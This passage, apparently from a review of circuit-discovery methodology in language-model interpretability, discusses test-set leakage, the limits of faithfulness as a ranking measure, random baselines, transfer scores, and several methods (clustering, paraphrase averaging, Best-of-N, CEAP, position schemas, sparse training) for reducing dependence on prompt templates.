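Test data can also leak into the circuit when researchers use it to choose the circuit's size. In the usual workflow that Rai and colleagues describe, researchers add top-ranked edges until the circuit reaches a target faithfulness on the held-out test set, so they evaluate the circuit on prompts that helped define it.

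If the search adds edges until the circuit scores 0.80 on the test set, the reported score is partly a product of that stopping rule. The paper will report about 0.80 for almost any ranking of the edges, so only the number of edges is informative. The score also tends to be too high. If the test prompts happen to raise every circuit's score by 0.03, a circuit with a true faithfulness of 0.77 passes, and the search stops too early.

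The same thing happens when researchers use test scores to choose ACDC's threshold, the type of ablation, or the best of several runs. They can avoid this by making every such choice on validation prompts and using the test prompts only once. If the validation prompts share templates with the discovery set, however, tuning will favour circuits that suit those templates, and a final test on held-out templates can only measure the resulting overfitting. Validation prompts therefore need templates that appear in neither the discovery set nor the test set.

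Two of the studies here avoid choosing a circuit size. Mueller and colleagues average over a range of sizes, and Geng and colleagues give each circuit the same size as a reference circuit published by earlier researchers.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Even with clean splits, a researcher may have to choose among several circuits of the same size. Geng and colleagues tested how well faithfulness guides this choice. They ran four discovery methods 30 times each on 14 tasks, with 100 discovery prompts per run, which produced 1,680 circuits. Four of the tasks (IOI, greater-than, completing Python documentation, and predicting the letters of acronyms) use pretrained language models. The other ten use small models that earlier researchers had trained to contain a known circuit.

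For every pair of different circuits from the same task and method, they compared two measurements:

- Validation faithfulness: how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the model's on 100 prompts, using KL divergence.
- Held-out behaviour: how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model on 100 other prompts. For greater-than, any valid year counts as correct.

A pair of circuits is misranked if the one that scores better on faithfulness has the worse held-out behaviour. The table gives the results for the pretrained models, including the average difference in held-out behaviour within the misranked pairs, in percentage points. Edge-SP is a method that learns which edges to keep.

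| Method | Misranked, resample ablation | Cost | Misranked, zero ablation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 | 44.1% | 4.07 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 37.6% | 1.44 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 39.9% | 1.40 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 | 42.9% | 11.75 |

Choosing between two circuits by faithfulness selects the worse one in roughly one pair in five when faithfulness is measured with resample ablation. With zero ablation, the choice is little better than chance, partly because the held-out measure always uses resample ablation, whichever ablation the validation score uses.

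The resampling figures are less serious than they sound. When a circuit agrees with the model on 98% of prompts, a sample of 100 gives that rate a standard error of about 1.4 points. Testing both circuits on the same prompts, with three different replacement prompts for each, reduces the noise in a comparison. Even so, an average loss of one or two points suggests that many misranked pairs are circuits of nearly equal quality. The two measures also test different things, so a circuit that closely matches the model's probabilities can still give a different answer when the model's top two answers are nearly tied.

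Geng and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other scores, logit difference and a difference in probabilities. Among the discovered circuits for pretrained models, all three scores ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons (8.5%). In 144 of these, just under 1% of the total, the higher-ranked circuit was at least five points worse.

For IOI, the choice of method matters more than which of its circuits is chosen. EAP-IG's circuits agreed with GPT-2 small on an average of 98.1% of the test prompts, compared with 94.7% for ACDC, 90.5% for EAP and 85.6% for Edge-SP. Wang and colleagues' manual circuit agreed on 99.0%.

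Geng and colleagues also produced misrankings without any discovery method, by swapping some of a known circuit's components for others while keeping its size fixed. On the four pretrained tasks with resample ablation, this gave 2,879 misranked pairs, 333 of which involved a loss of at least five points. A better search algorithm can't fix these cases, because the better circuit is already available but scores lower.

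They attribute this to ablation changing the inputs to the remaining parts of the circuit. One circuit may perform better with the replacement signals without being a better account of the intact model. To test this, they took 100 misrankings that appeared on both the validation and the test prompts and restored some of the model's original signals outside the circuits. They tried up to 50 subsets of these signals for each misranking. In 96 cases at least one subset corrected the ranking, but a typical subset might not.

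In the restoration experiment, the test set caught repairs that did not generalize. When the researchers restored about 80% of the available groups of connections, they found a repair on the validation prompts in 92 cases, and all 92 held on the test prompts. When they restored only 5%, they found 72 repairs, and 60 held. The smaller repairs were more often specific to the prompts used to find them.

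A method that produces faithful circuits can also fail to find the right edges. Mueller and colleagues trained a small model to do IOI using a known circuit, then measured how well each method ranked the true edges above the rest, on a scale where guessing gives about 0.5. The method that measures each edge's effect exactly, by ablating it, scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for randomly scored edges, although it produced the most faithful IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. They ran this slow method on fewer examples than the others, which may partly explain its low score.

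### Two mechanisms in one circuit

A held-out set drawn from the same mixture as the discovery set can't show that a circuit contains two mechanisms. For example, Rai and colleagues found a circuit on mixed arithmetic and entity-binding prompts. Its held-out scores of 0.92 and 0.70 don't show that the circuit for each task alone fails on the other task.

The result also held in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and with both plain EAP and direct edge ablation. The mixed circuit is mostly a union of parts of the two single-task circuits. Across all the mixtures, 88 to 99% of its edges also appeared in at least one of those circuits, and it included edges from both.

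A larger test set wouldn't reveal the mixture, because the mixed circuit works on both kinds of prompt. Even a template-held-out split could miss it if the new templates engage the same two mechanisms. To detect it, the researcher has to divide the discovery set, find a circuit on each part, and test each circuit on the other part. This is possible when the parts are known in advance, as with templates or name orders. The mixture may be harmless to someone who only wants a circuit that works, but a paper is wrong to describe it as the model's single method for doing the task.

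### Random circuits as a baseline

A faithfulness score needs a baseline, and the simplest is random circuits of the same size. Mueller and colleagues gave every edge a random score between −1 and 1, built circuits from the highest-scoring edges, and averaged the results over three runs. They measured the area between the faithfulness curve and the line at 1, so lower is better. Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75, while EAP-IG scored between 0.00 and 0.22.

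The random scores have a simple interpretation. The largest two circuits in the test contain half of the edges and all of them. If a circuit recovers nothing until every edge is present, its distance is close to 1 up to the halfway point and then falls in a straight line to 0:

distance ≈ (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75

Random circuits recover almost nothing even with half of the model's edges, but comparing a method against them can still expose a poor one. On IOI in Llama-3.1-8B, a non-causal method that follows similarities between activations scored 0.83, worse than the 0.74 for random circuits (lower is better).

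By the same arithmetic, a method can have a good average and still fail at the sizes researchers care about. Published circuits often have just 1 or 2% of the edges. Only a fiftieth of the range lies below 2%, while half lies between 50% and 100%. A hypothetical method whose circuits have zero faithfulness up to 2% of the edges and perfect faithfulness from 5% upwards would have a distance of only 0.03. EAP has the same distance for IOI in GPT-2 small, so we can't tell from that number whether its small circuits fail.

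Seth and colleagues build a similar comparison into CircuitKIT. It divides the circuit's score by the average score of random circuits of equal size, and also measures the gap in units of the random circuits' spread:

z = (circuit's score − average random score) / standard deviation of the random scores

In Gemma-2 2B, an IOI circuit made of whole heads and MLP blocks had a perfect patching score of 1.000, but its score in this comparison was only 1.2 times that of a random circuit. In Llama-3.2-1B, the ratio was 7.2. In seven of the 12 combinations of model and task, the random circuits scored zero or below, so the ratio was not meaningful.

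Geng and colleagues point to more formal statistical tests by Shi and colleagues (2024), which examine whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in it, and whether it is minimal. Random edges are a weak baseline because they rarely form an unbroken path from input to output. A circuit of the same size from another task is a stronger baseline because it contains working paths and the general-purpose components that many tasks share. Outperforming it is therefore better evidence that the circuit is specific to its task. Neither baseline tests for template overfitting unless the researcher runs it on new templates, because an overfitted circuit will easily outperform random edges on the old ones.

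### A single score for transfer

CircuitKIT also includes a test on a structural variant. It takes a circuit found on IOI and runs it on "double_io", a version of the task with two-sentence prompts, without searching for a new circuit. The transfer score is a ratio:

transfer = faithfulness on the new task / faithfulness on the original task

By default, the library uses a simpler version that divides the circuit's raw score on the new task by its raw score on the original. Seth and colleagues recommend the normalised version for measures that can be negative. The library marks that version as invalid when faithfulness on the original task is close to zero or negative.

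The built-in test is useful because researchers can run it with little extra work, but the ratio is hard to interpret. Nainani and colleagues' results for Wang and colleagues' circuit on prompts that repeat the indirect object's name show the problem. The last two columns give both versions of the score for these results, using Nainani and colleagues' plain ratio for faithfulness.

| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness | Transfer, raw | Transfer, from faithfulness |
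|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 | | |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 | 0.87 | 1.44 |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 | 1.02 | 2.89 |

The raw transfer score for TripleIO is a nearly perfect 1.02, even though the circuit's logit difference there is more than two and a half times the model's, because the raw score doesn't compare the circuit with the full model. The version based on faithfulness does, but the mismatch raises the score, so a reader who takes higher to mean better would conclude that the circuit transfers very well. A ratio can also make a bad circuit look good, since a circuit that scores 0.3 on both tasks has a transfer score of 1.

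Another CircuitKIT check comes closer to testing wording. It rephrases prompts or adds an irrelevant sentence, while keeping the answer the same, then divides the circuit's new score by its old one. This ratio has the same weakness as the raw transfer score, because the full model may also respond differently to the new wording. In both cases, it is safer to report both the circuit's and the full model's scores on each set of prompts, along with the score of a circuit found on the new prompts.

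### A protocol for template-based tasks

The following procedure combines the safeguards above. It needs more templates than many studies have used, but no new discovery method.

1. Write down which prompts the claim covers, then write templates that vary as much as the claim does. Group near-copies together. Two templates that differ only in "store" and "station" belong in the same split, as do the ABBA and BABA versions of one template.
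2. Divide the templates into discovery, validation and test groups before running anything. With 43 templates, 20, 10 and 13 would be reasonable. Give each group its own names and objects, and keep a few prompts with old names in new templates to separate the two effects.
3. Find circuits on the discovery templates only, with the same number of prompts from each, so that no template dominates the average.
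4. Choose the method, the type of ablation and the size of the circuit on the validation templates. Compare candidate circuits by their agreement with the model's answers as well as by faithfulness, and treat small differences as ties.
5. Freeze the circuit and run it once on the test templates. For each template, report the model's score, the circuit's score and faithfulness, and add the scores of random circuits and of a home circuit found on separate prompts from that template.
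6. Report the average and the worst template, where "worst" means furthest from 1 in either direction. Run the worst template again with fresh prompts, because the most extreme of several noisy scores tends to exaggerate.
7. Give a noise floor for each comparison. Resampling the prompts within a template shows how precise that template's score is. Resampling whole templates shows how precise the average is. Repeating discovery with new prompts shows how much depends on the particular discovery set.
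8. Test structural variants, such as passive sentences or three people, separately. If the circuit fails on them, narrow the claim or find a circuit that covers them.

With only 15 templates, a fixed test set would be very small. The researcher can instead run the circuit search five times, leaving out three different templates each time, so that every template is held out once. Because this produces five circuits, it measures how well the whole procedure generalises. The researcher can then apply the same procedure to all 15 templates to find the final circuit.

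An invented set of results for four test templates shows how to read the report:

| Test template | Circuit's faithfulness | Home circuit | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| D | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.05 |

The circuit is about as good as the home circuit on A and B, slightly worse on C, and useless as an account of D, so its average of 0.77 could wrongly suggest that it is mediocre on all four. The average is also imprecise. Its standard error across templates is about 0.11, and thousands more prompts from these four templates would hardly reduce it. Only more templates would show whether D is a rare exception or whether a quarter of all wordings behave like it.

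## Can circuit discovery be made less dependent on the template?

Several methods partly reduce circuit discovery's dependence on the template, but researchers have mostly tested them on the same wordings they used for discovery, so it is unclear whether any of them would fix a circuit that fails on a held-out template. The methods change which prompts go into an average, how edges are scored, how token positions line up across prompts, or how the model is trained.

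### Grouping prompts before averaging

The usual methods average edge scores over a dataset that may contain several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues add one step, which sorts the prompts into groups before any averaging takes place. They call the version they tested DCD-Cluster (DCD stands for data-driven circuit discovery). It has five steps:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately, using EAP-IG.
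2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of top-scoring edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, ignoring signs. Each prompt becomes a list of ones and zeros, with one entry per edge.
3. Compress each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis.
4. Divide the prompts into K clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts nearby points together.
5. Run an ordinary discovery method on each cluster, which gives K circuits instead of one.

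In the invented example with two templates, grouping would keep edge a for template A and edge b for template B, where edge a has no effect.

Rai and colleagues first tested whether clustering could separate prompts from different tasks. They mixed IOI prompts with sequence-completion prompts in GPT-2 small, using three variants of each task. DCD-Cluster produced seven clusters, and none contained prompts from both tasks. The sequence-completion circuits were highly faithful on held-out sequence prompts, but their faithfulness was close to zero on almost all IOI prompts. The IOI circuits showed the reverse. As a control, the researchers divided the same prompts at random. Each random group contained prompts from both tasks, and its circuit worked on both.

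The IOI clusters matched the variants less well. One cluster corresponded to three-person prompts, one to two-person prompts and two to prompts with letters instead of names, but only one of the two letter circuits did best on letter prompts.

The more relevant test uses variants of a single task. For the seven pairs of variants in which neither variant's circuit transferred to the other, the clusters largely separated the variants. All of the IOI prompts and 87 to 99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. The faithfulness results were weaker. Different circuits clearly covered different variants in four of the seven pairs and partly did so in a fifth. Random groups, whose circuits should behave alike, produced a similar boundary in two of the seven pairs, so the difference between clustering and random grouping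 was small.

For the other 129 pairs, DCD-Cluster did not consistently produce more structure than random grouping. It therefore works best where the mechanisms differ most. These tests also favoured the method, because Rai and colleagues set K to the known number of variants. Someone with an unlabelled dataset would have to choose K without knowing that number. The automatic rule that Rai and colleagues used for the mixed tasks divided the smaller datasets too finely.

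The held-out prompts came from the same variants as the discovery prompts, so the results are weak evidence about unseen wordings. Rai and colleagues also do not settle how to choose which of the K circuits should explain a new template. They checked that the circuits jointly cover the held-out prompts by giving each prompt the score of its best-suited circuit, but this requires trying all the circuits first. A stricter test would assign a new template to a cluster from its edge scores and only then measure the faithfulness of that cluster's circuit.

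### Averaging over paraphrases

Another approach is to vary the wording deliberately and keep what stays the same across the variations. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this with Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), which uses the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights. This gradient measures how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. SCA doesn't use corrupted prompts for discovery, so its circuits can't depend on how a researcher corrupts the template.

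1. Take 100 prompts and write five paraphrases of each. Compute the gradient for every paraphrase and average the five, which leaves one gradient per prompt.
2. Divide the weights into blocks, one for the attention heads and one for the MLP in each layer. GPT-2 small has 24 such blocks.
3. In each block, stack the 100 averaged gradients and apply singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of their size. Keep the leading directions that together account for 95% of the squared size.
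4. Score each attention head and each MLP weight matrix, then rank them.

The score in the last step is a product:

score(unit) = consistency of its block × the unit's share of the kept directions

Consistency is high when the 100 gradients point in similar directions within the block. The share measures how much of the kept directions lies in the unit's weights, divided by the number of those weights so that large units don't score higher just because of their size.

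The IOI paraphrases vary more than Wang and colleagues' templates. They include forms such as "It was at the X that S gave a Y to", split sentences, and verbs such as "handed" and "offered". A language model drafted the paraphrases and the researchers checked them, but they are still templates, and all of them end in "to".

In GPT-2 small, SCA's ten top-ranked heads were all among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit. This is a good result for a method that doesn't use corrupted prompts, but EAP-IG also got ten out of ten. SCA did worse further down the ranking. Its average precision, which measures how well a ranking puts the known heads first, was 0.694, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for EAP and its variants and about 0.18 for a random order. SCA ranked the name movers and S-inhibition heads highly but missed many induction and duplicate-token heads, which act earlier in the circuit.

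If averaging over paraphrases removes the effect of wording, more paraphrases should help, at least up to a point. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of paraphrases and averaged the results over three runs.

| Paraphrases per prompt | Known heads in the top ten | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.7 | 0.677 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 0.669 |
| 5 | 9.3 | 0.660 |
| 8 | 9.0 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 0.653 |
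| 15 | 8.7 | 0.651 |

The scores tend to fall slightly as the number of paraphrases rises. The differences are small, and five paraphrases did best when the researchers counted known heads in the top 26. But the table gives no sign that adding paraphrases improves the circuit, and it can't show whether paraphrasing helped at all because it has no row for a single wording.

This may be partly because SCA averages the five paraphrases of each prompt before the decomposition, so the decomposition never compares one wording with another. It finds directions that the 100 prompts share. If the model handles two wordings differently, both sets of directions enter every average and can survive as leading directions. Averaging cancels wording effects only if they behave like random noise around one shared computation, and that assumption is in doubt. For IOI, the gradients of two paraphrases of the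 same prompt were on average 57% as far apart as the averaged gradients of two different prompts, so the wording had a considerable effect.

The measure of success is also poorly suited to this purpose, because Wang and colleagues found their 26 heads on templated prompts, so a method scores well by reproducing the template-based answer. The paper's other main test replaces the activations of the top-ranked heads with corrupted ones and measures how quickly performance falls. On that test, SCA was comparable to EAP and its variants on most of 12 tasks in GPT-2 small. This result shows that the heads matter to the behaviour, but not that they are enough to reproduce it.

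The researchers don't report a faithfulness test on held-out paraphrases in the main text or appendices. They wrote 15 paraphrases of each IOI prompt, so they could rank the heads using ten and test the resulting circuit on the other five. Ranking heads would still miss some template dependence. Franco and colleagues found that circuits for different wordings differed more in the signals passed along their edges than in which heads they used.

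### A circuit for a single prompt

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) look for a circuit that explains the model's answer to a single prompt, rather than one circuit for the whole task. This avoids averaging over templates, but edge scores from a single prompt are noisy. With 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits found on individual IOI prompts recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on those prompts. A circuit found from the averaged scores recovered roughly 65% of the model's performance on the dataset.

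Wu and Barez attribute the weaker result partly to noisy gradients and partly to scoring each edge alone, when edges can have different effects in combination. Their remedy is called Best-of-N:

1. Collect up to nine paraphrases of the prompt.
2. Score the edges separately on the original and on each paraphrase.
3. Build one circuit of the chosen size from each set of scores, which gives up to ten circuits.
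4. Run all of them on the original prompt and keep the most faithful.

The method selects one circuit rather than averaging several. As a baseline, Wu and Barez averaged the edge scores over the prompt and its paraphrases, but this did no better than using the original prompt alone. They suggest that averaging may weaken edges that matter only for the original wording. The result is evidence against paraphrase averaging as a general fix, although they measured faithfulness on one prompt rather than on the whole task.

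To compare circuits they use a bounded version of faithfulness:

bounded faithfulness = 1 − min(|1 − normalised faithfulness|, 1)

A circuit with a normalised faithfulness of 0.6 or 1.4 scores 0.6, and anything below 0 or above 2 scores 0. These limits prevent a few prompts with tiny denominators from dominating an average, but a small absolute error on such a prompt can still give a score of 0.

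The gains were large on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Best-of-N circuits with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the total, had an average score of about 0.6. EAP-IG, run on the original question alone, needed about 200,000 edges, more than half of the total, to reach that score. For MMLU, GPT-4o reworded the question to produce the paraphrases. For IOI, by contrast, the "paraphrases" were nine other prompts drawn at random from the dataset, and for arithmetic they were the same numbers in a different order.

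Some of the improvement comes from having ten attempts. The method keeps the best circuit and reports its score on the prompt used to choose it, so adding paraphrases cannot lower the score. Wu and Barez ran controls for this. The best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 on the astronomy questions until the circuits exceeded 50,000 edges. Adding random noise to the original edge scores, or swapping some of the edges, found some small and faithful circuits, but paraphrases worked better. Paraphrases therefore contribute something beyond extra attempts, though they may help partly by perturbing a noisy ranking.

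The circuits from different IOI prompts also had edges in common. For one randomly chosen prompt, Wu and Barez compared seven circuits of 500 edges each: one from the whole dataset, one from the prompt itself and one from each of five of its paraphrases. All seven shared 66 edges. Another 23 appeared in every circuit except the original prompt's, so a researcher who used only that prompt would have missed them.

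Wu and Barez find a small, faithful circuit for one answer, even on questions that have no template. They do not claim that the circuit applies to other prompts or present it as a general mechanism. Best-of-N often finds a circuit on a paraphrase that works on the original question, but this does not show that circuits generally transfer between wordings. The method reports only the best of several circuits, and the typical one could be much worse. Reporting how every paraphrase's circuit scores on the original question would measure transfer.

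### More accurate edge scores

Some of the instability in circuits comes from the way EAP-IG scores edges, and a better formula can reduce it. As Wu and colleagues point out, an activation may change a lot in one of EAP-IG's steps between the corrupted and the original prompt and hardly at all in the next, yet every step counts equally. Their method, CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching), weights each gradient by the change that takes place in its own step:

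- EAP-IG: score = total change in activation × average gradient
- CEAP: score = sum over the steps of (gradient at that step × change in activation during that step)

Their proof includes an example with two edges, both of which feed directly into the output.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge 1, change in activation | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Edge 1, gradient | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Edge 2, change in activation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
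| Edge 2, gradient | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Edge 1 changes the output by 0.67 in total, because its largest movement comes when the output does not respond to it. Edge 2 changes the output by 1. CEAP gives exactly these scores. EAP-IG gives edge 1 a score of 5/3 × 2/3, or 1.11, and edge 2 a score of 1, so it ranks the less important edge first. (The scores in the paper are three times larger for EAP-IG, which does not affect the ranking.)

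Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches like these. In a real transformer, however, ablating the edges outside a circuit also changes the activations inside it, so the path used for scoring no longer matches the one the circuit follows.

To measure resampling variance, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the circuits found on each, using two sizes of GPT-2 and two of Pythia on subject-verb agreement, IOI and greater-than. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another as much as EAP-IG's or more. They were not consistently more faithful, so the gain is mainly in stability.

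Wu and colleagues ran these comparisons separately for each template, because they had found that different templates engage different circuits. The wording therefore never changed within a comparison. A simple model shows why better scores can't remove the effect of wording. Suppose an edge's score on a prompt has three parts:

score = general effect + effect of the template + variation between prompts

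If a researcher averages over T templates with n prompts each, and the parts vary independently, the variance of the average is:

variance = (template variance / T) + (prompt variance / (T × n))

If the template effect has a standard deviation of 0.1 and prompt variation has a standard deviation of 0.2, then with 1,000 prompts from one template, prompt variation contributes an error of only about 0.006, while the template contributes 0.1. A method that halves the prompt variation reduces its contribution to 0.003, but the total error remains about 0.1. The method could still affect which edges pass a cut-off when prompts are redrawn from the same template, because the template effect is the same in every draw, but it would do almost nothing when the template changes.

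More templates would reduce the first term. With 15 independent templates, the template error falls to about 0.026. This makes the average more stable, but the average can still be a mixture of two circuits.

Wu and colleagues found their two groups of subject-verb agreement circuits with CEAP, a more accurate method, so greater accuracy may even make the difference between templates easier to see.

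### Matching token positions across prompts

A circuit can also fail on a new wording because its edges refer to fixed token positions. The fourth token is "Mary" in "When John and Mary went to the store", but "the" in "John went to the store together with Mary". An edge from the fourth token to the last one would therefore start at the wrong word in the second sentence, even if the model uses the same head for the same purpose.

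Automated methods often avoid the problem by adding up an edge's scores over all positions and making one decision for the whole prompt. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can select the wrong edges. An edge with a large positive score at one position and a large negative score at another can total near zero, and an edge with small effects at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% depending on whether opposite scores could cancel, compared with 3.9% between subsets of the data under the same method.

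Haklay and colleagues therefore score each edge separately at each position, and include the links through which attention heads move information between positions. On the greater-than task, this produced similarly faithful circuits with far fewer edges. The prompts in that comparison all had the same number of tokens, and each position had the same meaning in every prompt, so positions did not need to be aligned across prompts.

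For more varied prompts, they introduce schemas. A schema divides each prompt into labelled spans, which can contain different numbers of tokens. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" could be the subject span. In another prompt the subject could be "Black Plague", and the method would treat both words as one position. Discovery then takes four steps:

1. Score the edges at every token position in each prompt.
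2. Add up the scores of all edges that run between the same components in the same two spans.
3. Average these sums over the dataset and select a circuit whose positions are spans.
4. To test the circuit on a prompt, convert each selected edge back into the corresponding edges between that prompt's tokens.

Language models can write the schemas and label the prompts. Haklay and colleagues report that circuits found with these automatic schemas were about as faithful as those found with human-designed schemas. Across two models and three tasks, circuits found with schemas were more faithful for their size than circuits that ignored position.

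Schemas handle differences in prompt length better than differences in order, because they assume that the spans come in the same sequence in every prompt. Haklay and colleagues leave a more flexible version to future work. A passive sentence, or one that introduces the two people separately, may put the same roles in a different order. Relabelling the words won't always fix this, because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. If a circuit includes a link from the subject to the indirect object, that link can't exist in a prompt where the indirect object comes first.

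If a prompt contains an extra sentence, that span has no counterpart in the circuit, so the researcher has to decide whether to leave it out or extend the schema. Wang and colleagues defined their circuit by roles instead of numbered positions, but the circuit outperformed the full model on Nainani and colleagues' DoubleIO prompts because no role covered the second mention of the indirect object. Labels used to align prompts can therefore hide a dependence on the template, particularly if the person or program assigning them knows the correct answer.

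### Training models with fewer connections

The remaining approach changes the model. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which most of the weights are zero. These models tend to have smaller circuits for a given task. Wu and colleagues tested models released by Gao and colleagues to see whether the circuits are smaller because sparsity forces a model to use one circuit for all templates.

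The models were built for Python code, so Wu and colleagues wrote two new tasks. In one, the model must close quoted text with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In the other, it must continue correctly after "else" or "elif", the keywords for alternative branches. They found a circuit for each prompt, each containing about 5.2% of the edges, and measured the average overlap between circuits from different templates.

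| Model | Overlap, quotation marks | Overlap, "else" and "elif" |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.306 | 0.363 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million | 0.312 | 0.392 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million | 0.342 | 0.450 |
| Dense, closest in test loss to the 3.7 million model | 0.369 | 0.393 |

Among the sparse models, circuits from different templates overlapped more as the number of nonzero weights fell. But on the quotation task, the dense model's circuits overlapped more than those of any sparse model. On the other task, they overlapped as much as those of the sparse model closest in test loss. Moving from a dense model to a comparable sparse one therefore did not increase the overlap between templates.

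A less encouraging explanation for the rise among the sparse models, suggested by Wu and colleagues, is that a sparser model may reuse the same components for several unrelated purposes instead of merging its procedures for one task. Overlap between the circuits for the two different tasks also increased, until it was comparable to the overlap between templates on the quotation task. The fixed circuit size may also contribute, because if fewer edges can carry useful information, a circuit with 5.2% of them may include many of the same edges whatever the prompt.

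Forcing more of the activations to be zero, in addition to the weights, did not help either. Among models with 3.7 million nonzero weights, those with sparse activations had overlaps of 0.21 to 0.26 on the quotation task, compared with 0.31 for the model without sparse activations.

All the circuits were highly faithful to their models, with average errors between 0.0004 and 0.032, so low faithfulness can't easily explain the low overlap between templates. But low overlap does not prove that the models use different mechanisms for different templates, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits that shared few edges but worked on one another's prompts. Running each template's circuit on the other templates would show whether sparse training makes circuits transfer better, even if it does not make them overlap more.
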